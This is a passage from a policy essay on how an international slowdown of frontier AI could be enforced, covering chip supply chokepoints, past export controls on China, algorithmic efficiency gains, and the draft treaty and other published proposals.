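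A supply state in the middle of the chain also depends on the states before it. If Taiwan refused to join a slowdown and kept selling to everyone, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could stop supplying its factories with machines, parts and repairs. Existing machines would run for a while without them, so forcing Taiwan to join this way would be slow and very costly. Still, this dependence suggests that Taiwan could not stay out for decades if the other three objected.

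If participants deny other countries access to a step in chip production, they limit only the chips those countries can make themselves. Participants would still have to stop the resale and smuggling of finished chips.

### A test: the equipment controls of 2022 to 2024

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already tried to cut China off from part of the chip supply chain. Their aim was to keep China from making advanced chips, not to slow frontier AI, but their controls show what happens when several countries have to restrict a step in the chain together.

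| In force | State | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines, by withholding the licence to export them to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Equipment for Chinese factories making advanced logic and memory chips, and work by Americans in those factories |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 kinds of chip-making equipment, including machines for cleaning, coating and etching |
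| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's newer immersion machines |
| November 2023 | United States | Some older immersion machines, if they were going to advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same older machines, now under Dutch licences |
| December 2024 | United States | High-bandwidth memory and 24 more kinds of equipment |

Japan followed the United States after nine months and the Netherlands after eleven. ASML still had licences to ship many of the newer immersion machines until the end of 2023, although the Dutch government partly revoked them just before they expired. Chinese factories therefore had more than a year's notice.

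China bought much more chip-making equipment after 2022. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, or from 14% of its total sales to 36%. By early 2024, about half of Japan's exports of chip-making equipment were going to China. Stockpiling doesn't account for the whole increase, since much of this was legal equipment for ordinary chips, and ASML was also filling old Chinese orders while other customers bought less. But some of the machines could also make advanced chips.

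In August 2023, before the Dutch rule took effect, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC had made it without EUV, by exposing the same layer several times on immersion machines. This method is slower and wastes more chips, but the American government had hoped to stop China from making chips that advanced at all.

SMIC has since improved the process. Its best process in mass production now fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, because SMIC has no EUV machines.

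The EUV control worked much better than the immersion controls. The Netherlands could impose it alone, and did so before ASML had shipped any EUV machines to China. Three governments had to agree on the immersion controls, which took time, and by the time they agreed, Chinese factories already had hundreds of immersion machines.

South Korean companies could sell high-bandwidth memory to China for even longer, until a ban in December 2024, and Huawei built up a large stock. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix and logic dies from TSMC. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the last of these stocks in 2026, about two years after the ban.

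The controls may also have given China a stronger reason to build its own equipment. It would surely have tried anyway, since Beijing was subsidising chip production long before 2022. But Chinese factories that can't buy the best foreign machines will accept worse domestic ones, and having these customers helps Chinese toolmakers improve. They have gone furthest in etching machines and in deposition machines, which add thin layers of material. Participants in a slowdown would face the same trade-off with any outsider large enough to have a chip industry, because restricting its access to equipment could also strengthen its own toolmakers.

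### What China can make in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips this year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or up to 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range.

Memory sets the limit. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identified it as the bottleneck more than a year ago, and Huawei has divided its 2026 production according to the memory it can get:

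- 750,000 chips use a slower, more ordinary kind of memory that Chinese factories already make in quantity.
- 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory from the old Samsung stock or from smugglers in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, most of it from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

Huawei designed the first group of chips for a part of running finished models that does not need such fast memory, which shows how a determined country can get around a chokepoint. These chips are less suited to training, so the total of 880,000 overstates how much Huawei's output adds to China's ability to build new models.

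Chinese lithography is further behind than Chinese memory. In July a Shanghai company, Aishengna, delivered its first five immersion machines, which a factory is now testing for 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese lithography makers plan to build about five machines in a year, compared with ASML's 130.

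China's EUV project has produced a prototype but no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source, while the sources in ASML's machines produce several hundred watts. A weaker source needs longer exposures, so the machine processes fewer wafers per hour. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the system three to five years from mass production, and the light source is only one part of the machine. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography until after 2030.

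Epoch AI predicts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking logic dies, but its first AI chip made this way is not due until 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack dies in 2028. Chinese memory production is growing faster. Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory is 73 times Huawei's this year, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

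A slowdown depends on absolute numbers, though. In a year, 80,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and Huawei's output this year is 11 times that many. Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory have the computing power of about 120,000 H100s, and at 40% utilization they could reach the limit in eight months.

They probably wouldn't be that efficient. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. If the same chips did useful work 25% of the time, they would need 13 months. Huawei can connect large numbers of its chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest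 in the world.

### If China stays out, and if it joins

If China stayed out of a slowdown, the other supply states could slow it down but not stop it. They could cut off its remaining supply of foreign memory and the parts for its foreign machines. Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That share of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times that 80,000. China would also have the chips it has already installed, and its factories would keep improving.

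China could also supply other outsiders, though for now it has few chips to spare. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, mostly from Chinese technology companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with the orders. But a government may export scarce goods for political reasons, and sending a friendly state 160,000 Ascend 950s would take about a tenth of this year's production. The Netherlands and South Korea could hinder such a sale only by making Chinese chips scarcer in general.

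If China joined, no country outside the slowdown would be close to being able to make AI chips domestically, and none could buy the production steps it lacked. China has spent years trying to copy those steps with enormous subsidies and some of the world's best engineers, and it still lacks one. Brazil or Turkey would start with far less. Russia has the strongest motive of the remaining countries because it is already under Western sanctions, but its chip factories are decades behind.

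China would have to restrict its toolmakers as well as its chip designers. Five immersion machines a year are too few to affect the world market, but the wafer calculation above suggests that one or two good ones would matter to a country outside the agreement. If the Chinese machines work well, China, like the Netherlands and Japan, will have to refuse to sell such machines to outsiders.

A slowdown will become harder to enforce without China's consent over time. In 2026, the other countries in the chip supply chain can still cut off the supply of EUV lithography machines and most high-bandwidth memory without China's help. If Chinese companies can make both in the 2030s, the other countries will no longer be able to block any step of AI chip production on their own.

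### Pax Silica

Most of the governments that would have to agree on chip supply already belong to one group, Pax Silica. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. The ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the seven original signatories of the group's declaration. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

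The newer members include the Netherlands, Germany, India, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, the Philippines, Greece, Sweden, Finland, Norway, Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Every state in the table of production steps except Taiwan and China is therefore a signatory.

Taiwan issued a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 supporting the group's principles, and it attended the June summit as a non-signatory, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026). American officials have hinted that it may sign later. Many members do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which makes it awkward for Taiwan to formally join any international agreement. A slowdown would need a similar arrangement for Taiwan to take part without signing, particularly if China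 were included.

Fewer states have signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which goes further on protecting sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as signatories. The Netherlands, which has the strongest chokepoint of all, is not on the list, and neither are Germany and Taiwan.

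Pax Silica has no binding rules. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible results and noted criticism that the group is unfocused and centred on the United States. The State Department announced $250 million for a Pax Silica fund in March, but *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) could not establish how much of it the government had spent.

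### Why a coalition against China is not a coalition for a slowdown

Pax Silica is meant to help its members build more AI than China. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads it, called it a place to discuss "how we compete with China in AI", Asia Times reported. At the June summit, Helberg said governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement there that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

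The two purposes lead to opposite policies on chips. Pax Silica rewards members with access to American AI technology, including chips. Every large shipment to the Gulf or India strengthens the coalition against China but also creates another host state that a slowdown would have to cover. A country that joined to get chips might well leave if membership began to mean fewer chips.

The coalition also aims to exclude China, whose participation a long slowdown needs. Beijing is unlikely to believe that a group founded to compete with it has become a neutral body for AI safety. To get China to accept limits, the members will probably have to offer it something that Pax Silica exists to deny, such as access to chips for permitted uses. Some members might refuse, since Japanese and South Korean companies gain from China's exclusion.

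Still, a slowdown would require much of the same practical work. Helberg has said the members will work on aligning their export controls, which could help avoid delays like those of 2022 to 2024. The group also plans a system for verifying cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in American funding. Bean suggests the system's tracking data could help enforce export controls on chips. Officials who already know which machines matter and who buys them could apply the same lists to a slowdown within months, if their governments told them to.

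The existing coalition therefore does more to shorten the preparation for a slowdown than to make an agreement more likely. It would help most if the United States and China first reached a deal and then asked the other countries in the chip supply chain to enforce it. Most of those countries depend heavily on trade with both, so they have less reason to resist when the two agree.

### How long a supply cut takes to work

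Controlling supply does not affect chips already installed, and how soon it has any effect depends on which step of the supply chain the participants block. A ban on selling finished chips stops an outsider from adding more as soon as the last deliveries arrive. A ban on memory works once the outsider's stocks run out, which took about two years for Huawei. A ban on lithography machines takes longest, because a chip factory can use a machine for decades if it can get spare parts. It mainly prevents new factories and does little to limit those that already have the machines.

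The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects outsiders' stocks to shrink gradually, as chips break down with use and become obsolete. Obsolescence matters a great deal to a cloud company whose competitors have better chips. It matters less to an outsider trying to reach a fixed level of training compute, because a five-year-old chip does as many operations per second as it did when it was new. The older chip costs more in electricity than a newer one for the same computation, but a government could afford that.

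Breakdowns help a slowdown more, but they remove chips slowly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would be lost per year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so the true rate may be lower, although it could rise as chips age or spare parts run out.

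The next table takes an outsider with 200,000 H100-equivalents and no new supply. It shows how long the outsider would keep more than 80,000.

| Chips lost each year | Time until fewer than 80,000 remain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 18 years |
| 9% | 10 years |
| 20% | 4 years |

Even in the fastest case, the outsider would have years to do a training run that takes less than five months. But a supply cut can keep a country with 5,000 chips from ever getting 80,000, and most countries are in that position.

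## How better algorithms enlarge the set of countries over time

As algorithms become more efficient, training a model to a given capability takes fewer chips, so more countries have enough of them. A cut in the chip supply can't stop researchers in a country with 5,000 chips from working out how to do with them what now takes 80,000.

If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP to train today takes

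C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. The number of chips falls at the same rate if the training run lasts as long as before. A country with N chips therefore has enough after

t = ln(N₀ / N) / ln g

years, where N₀ is the number of chips the run would need today.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the highest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days if each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (40% use). If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, about 3,700 chips could do the same job in the same time after three years, and about 410 could after five. The original cluster draws about 100 megawatts, and satellites would very likely find it. The 410 chips draw 0.4 megawatts and would fit inside a few shipping containers.

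No complete list shows how many countries have that many chips, but the illustrative shares used earlier give a rough idea. In the middle case, the third-ranked country has 3% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, and each country after it has five-sixths as many as the one before. The table counts the countries, including the United States and China, that would have enough chips for the run if nobody acquired any more.

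| Years from now | Efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 countries | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 25 | 42 | Any country with one chip |

With a threefold gain from better algorithms, about six more countries become able to do the run each year. The totals are probably too high, because they pool all the chips in a country, including those that serve paying customers. If the bridge-power blueprint's much lower chip count for the G7 is right, hardly any third country could do the run today. With fewer chips, each country would reach that point later, but about as many would still join each year. A country would also need people who can use the chips.

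The formula also gives a date for particular clusters.

| H100-equivalents | 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (Mistral's cluster for Large 4) | 4.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 3,000 (rented for South Korea's first contest) | 7.5 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 14.7 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 (the most that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored) | 18.6 years | 8.0 years | 3.8 years |

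If algorithms improve at the slow rate, a five-year slowdown could exclude almost everyone with fewer than 10,000 chips. At the fast rate, it would have to cover even people who own a single rack.

### How fast efficiency is rising

The usual source for a threefold annual gain is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covered pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, but progress was uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute 7.2-fold by itself, equal to almost two years of average progress.

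Other measurements from that period agree fairly well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a nine-month halving time for image recognition. It also cites a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

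Most of these figures leave out post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful one, where much recent progress has happened. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, tries to include post-training. Ho now guesses that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use.

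Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, got an even higher figure in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025). For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached that level shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

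The method is very noisy. One score level implies a 30,000-fold gain a year, partly because Grok 3 reached it with an enormous amount of compute and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. When a reader objected that such wasteful models were driving the result, Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 and reran the analysis. The average gain fell to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and reasoning models partly replace training compute with extra computation for every answer.

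A comparison of two Alibaba models suggests that the high figures are at least partly real. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall at least 40-fold a year, although Scher chose the pair because both models were unusually efficient.

Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match what a leader has already done. Much of the reduction comes from distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Catch-up is the right measure for a slowdown that sets its limit at the present frontier, but if the limit were higher, a country outside the slowdown would have no leader to copy as it approached that limit. A tenfold gain is therefore a reasonable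 guess for a limit at or below the best published models, and a threefold gain for a limit well above them.

### Whether small developers get the same gains

These estimates mostly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) points out that this proportion may instead grow with the size of the run. If so, countries with few chips would gain less than the formula suggests.

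Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without particular inventions. Together, the inventions they tested cut the compute needed for training by less than tenfold, and they estimate that those they couldn't test cut it by less than another tenfold. The combined reduction is less than a hundredfold, whereas the 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold reduction from 2012 to 2023.

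They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage was about sixfold in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold in a run 30 times as large. If the trend held up to about 10²² FLOP, the scale they use for 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. The transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data both help large runs more than small ones, and they estimate that the two together account for 88% of all progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

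*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises Gundlach's findings as a yearly gain from better algorithms of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Other small experiments also find slow progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The compute needed for a given score on ten easy tests fell 1.57-fold a year.

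I wouldn't be proper to read these results as showing that small countries are harmless.

Running 410 chips for 145 days performs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 200,000 times the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment and over a hundred times the scale that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. By 2026 standards, 410 chips is very few, but a country with that many could do runs large enough to get most of the gains that depend on scale. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain, because none of the experiments behind it went above 10¹⁸ FLOP.

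### Whether progress would continue during a slowdown

The formula assumes that efficiency keeps rising at the same rate after the leading companies stop. That might not happen, because their research uses a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

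Large experiments matter because small ones can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues warn that the most valuable methods may look unremarkable in small tests, so researchers without much compute could miss them. They conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago team's similar finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

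*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, reaches a less reassuring conclusion by estimating the compute used to develop individual inventions. It catalogues 36 pretraining inventions used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more computation than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Nine needed hardly any computation. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could now perform in 28 hours.

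Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so the figures leave out failed attempts, most later tests at full scale, and the secret methods of closed companies. Among inventions that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical one in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the largest run the draft treaty allows.

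The two sets of findings are compatible, because coming up with an idea can take little compute even if proving that it works at scale takes a lot. After a halt, an outsider with a few thousand chips could still do plenty of the work that needs little compute and some of the work that needs more. It could also spend years adopting methods that the leaders had already tested. Progress would probably slow down, but a plan that depends on it stopping would be very risky.

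### When AI systems do the research

An outsider may not need many human researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI systems improve the algorithms used to build better AI systems, progress could accelerate without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop would have to be to sustain itself. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain has to make AI research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, or about half over 4.5 points. The loop was therefore too weak to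 sustain itself in September 2026, but they also found that it had been getting stronger.

Even a loop that can't sustain itself makes research faster. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field does research ten times as fast as AI that can only automate machine-learning engineering. An outsider could use such a system without having trained it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model that could automate AI research were published or stolen, a country with a few hundred chips could use it to develop better algorithms.

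Automated AI research would still face bottlenecks. AI systems need chips for experiments just as human researchers do, and they may speed up only part of the work. If two steps of training each use half the compute, improving one until it needs almost no compute only doubles overall efficiency. Data could also run short, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that shortages will slow the acceleration without stopping it.

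AI agents did poorly in an early practical test. METR (2026) had them work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. After more than $10,000 of runs, METR estimated the agents' "expenditure horizon", its measure of how far they can take such work, at $0 to $3,000. The test was preliminary, and models have improved since it was done in July.

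In Epoch AI's article, Ho expects the shortage of compute to hold back automated research but gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would rise by five orders of magnitude in a year. A gain of that size would reduce the 100,000 chips in the example to one. No set of participating countries would be enough after that, so a lasting slowdown has to begin before AI can do most AI research, or else keep such models from nonparticipants.

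### Restricting research as well as compute

A limit on training compute becomes weaker every year if research continues. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five years and eight months. If efficiency grew tenfold every year, it would take two years and eight months. Developers in participating countries could then reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent without exceeding the limit.

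Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would soon have to monitor very small machines. After five years of threefold yearly gains, the limit would be 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that much computation in about a week. Scher and colleagues fear that home computers would eventually be powerful enough too, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it worked.

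They therefore want to ban research aimed at more capable general AI, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They also want the ban because progress can come suddenly. In the illustration above, another invention as good as the transformer would add about 11 countries to the set at once, with little warning. A method outside deep learning might need so little compute that counting chips would be useless.

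Inspectors would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and checks on permitted training. Medium-sized runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants to make it illegal for citizens of participating countries to fund, host, teach or publish such research anywhere. Researchers who moved to a non-participating country to continue it would risk arrest.

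If such a ban reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.6-fold, the run in the example would still need about 9,500 chips after five years, and 25 countries would have enough instead of 42. Barnett thinks any government that wants to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably need some restriction on research.

Because ideas spread, a research ban has to include countries that a limit on chips could safely leave out. A country with eight H100s can't train a frontier model, but its researchers could discover a better method and publish it, and every other country outside the ban could then use it. The draft's supporters reply that few people can do this work, so a government could hardly recruit many of them unnoticed. This argument is weaker if a handful of researchers are enough, or if AI does the research.

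Defining the forbidden research is also difficult. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over six years, while better model designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. Much of the work on data consists of collecting and filtering text, which looks like ordinary software engineering. A ban that left out this work might miss most of the progress at the scale of the experiment, but including it would affect many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

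Governments unwilling to open military data centres would probably also refuse to open secret research programmes. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only because they think the alternative is worse. For a one-year slowdown, the gain in the table is probably too small to justify restricting research. Over five years or more, I see no way for controls on chips alone to keep the number of countries from growing.

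### Better chips and training across many sites

Hardware also improves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run increase in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of 4.5 every year. At the 2025 price in the draft treaty, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 100,000 chips in the example cost $3.1 billion. Hardware for the same job would cost about $34 million after three years and $1.7 million after five.

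A supply cut can deny an outsider the 1.5-fold gain from hardware, but not the threefold gain from algorithms. Gan found that growing stocks of chips among participants shorten the time each country has to respond to cheating.

Training across many sites would make small clusters more dangerous. Newer training methods need much less communication between chips, and Barnett reports that both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish them. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year for five years, 26 groups of 16 chips could complete a training run that takes 100,000 chips today, provided they could work together without losing speed. Each group would be small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty.

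Several countries outside the agreement could also combine their chips, so a country might matter even if it never had enough by itself. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A capable government could probably disguise the traffic, and lowering the size limit would mean inspecting many more places.

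A developer can also compensate for a smaller training run by letting the finished model work longer on each problem. This extra computation is easier to control if it requires a large cluster, because inspectors would already be watching large clusters.

### When the leaders become more efficient too

Better algorithms also help the countries with the most chips. If 410 chips can do what 100,000 did five years earlier, then 100,000 can do what would have taken 24 million. The leaders keep their lead, and they widen it if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale.

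That is a good answer for a government that fears being overtaken, at least under pacing. It doesn't help if the danger comes from any model reaching a certain level of capability. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when someone else has a better model. Under a halt, the leaders have also agreed not to use their greater efficiency to build stronger models, while an outsider can use its own efficiency gains to reach the limit.

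The leaders could still use a head start to prepare defences. By the formula, a country with a hundredth of the leader's chips reaches the same capability 4.2 years after the leader if efficiency triples every year, and two years after if it rises tenfold every year. Two years might be enough to repair most of the important software. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be enough against biological weapons, which may be cheap to use and very hard to defend against. No head start would protect anyone from a superintelligence that its developer could not control.

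## Which countries the published proposals include, and what they do about the rest

Four published proposals for a slowdown differ widely in which countries they would sign up and what they would do about the others.

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge and ask every other country to join. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) also starts with those two countries and, according to Rodriguez and Cox, would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an agreement between NATO's members and China. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that needs active help from only five states.

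| Proposal | Members | What members may not do | Duration | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, then all states | Train above 10²⁴ FLOP, or research more capable general AI | Unlimited, possibly decades | No chips or chip-making machines, then sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Plan A | United States and China, then states with major AI programmes or a part of the chip supply chain | Exceed a capability ceiling that both powers raise together | About a decade, until 2040 | An offer of AI access and shared wealth in return for following the rules |
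| Finke | NATO members and China | Train above a compute threshold, at a level left open | Five years, with an optional two more | Pressure to sign, and members may leave on four months' notice |
| Belfield | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Sell advanced chips to states without certified safety rules | Open-ended | No advanced chips until certified |

Belfield's agreement would let certified states go on training larger models under safety rules, and an International AI Agency would check them much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants. The agreement is therefore not a slowdown, but it is included here because it shows how few states could deny advanced chips to the rest.

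### Who is missing from each list

Finke chose NATO and China as a pessimistic case, to check that an agreement could last even if some capable countries stayed out. The list is not a recommendation, since members would press other countries to sign and would probably succeed.

Taken literally, it includes 33 countries but leaves out three of Belfield's five (Taiwan, Japan and South Korea), as well as India and the Gulf states. Companies in the excluded countries make most of the world's advanced logic chips and high-bandwidth memory. The United States could forbid Nvidia to sell to these countries, and the Netherlands could refuse them new lithography machines, but TSMC and Samsung could keep making chips to other designs on the machines they already have.

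Finke would let members leave with four months' notice if an outsider gets enough chips to train at the limit. The notice period is based on the fastest frontier data centre so far, which took about four months to build. Such an agreement lasts only until one capable outsider catches up. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, South Korea's planned cluster could catch up about two years after it starts running.

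Roughly a dozen states meet Plan A's criterion today, based on the developers and suppliers described in earlier sections. The criterion does not cover host states such as Brazil, which plans large data centres but has no major AI programme and no important role in making AI chips. Plan A would deal with such countries by controlling chips. Factories would ship new chips only to licensed customers, and the two powers would trace existing ones.

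In the scenario, third countries also serve as hosts. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each power could move against the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option but leave it out of their draft.

Belfield expected the International AI Agency to consist of American allies without China. In 2024 the five states looked sufficient because one to three companies controlled many steps in chip production. By comparison, each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. China can now make enough chips to pass 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, so the five states can no longer keep it below that limit, though they can still keep every other country below it.

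### The limits in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed rules of the four. They would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s unregistered, and the last column below shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit at 40% utilization.

| Activity | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | 5 years |
| Training an existing model further, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | 6 months |
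| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Approved methods only, with inspectors' consent | 18 days |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No restriction | |

Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and 50% use, which shortens the times to two years, ten weeks and one week, respectively. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore break the second rule within months without being monitored.

The second rule exists because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft lets people keep using them but limits how far anyone may improve them. The limit is tight by current standards. If Mistral used its whole cluster for the three weeks of reinforcement learning after the Large 4 preview, that stage alone used about 70 times as much compute as the limit allows.

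American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written consent at the site before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s passes 10²² FLOP in about seven hours, so the rule would cover much ordinary university and company research. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Members also have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and move it into a monitored facility. That deadline looks unrealistic because, according to an appendix to the same draft, governments would not find clusters just above 16 until the second year. They would find clusters of 10,000 on the first day, of 1,000 by the tenth day and of 100 by about the hundredth.

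The limits have to fall as algorithms improve, so the head of the technical body may change them immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

### Why the lists differ

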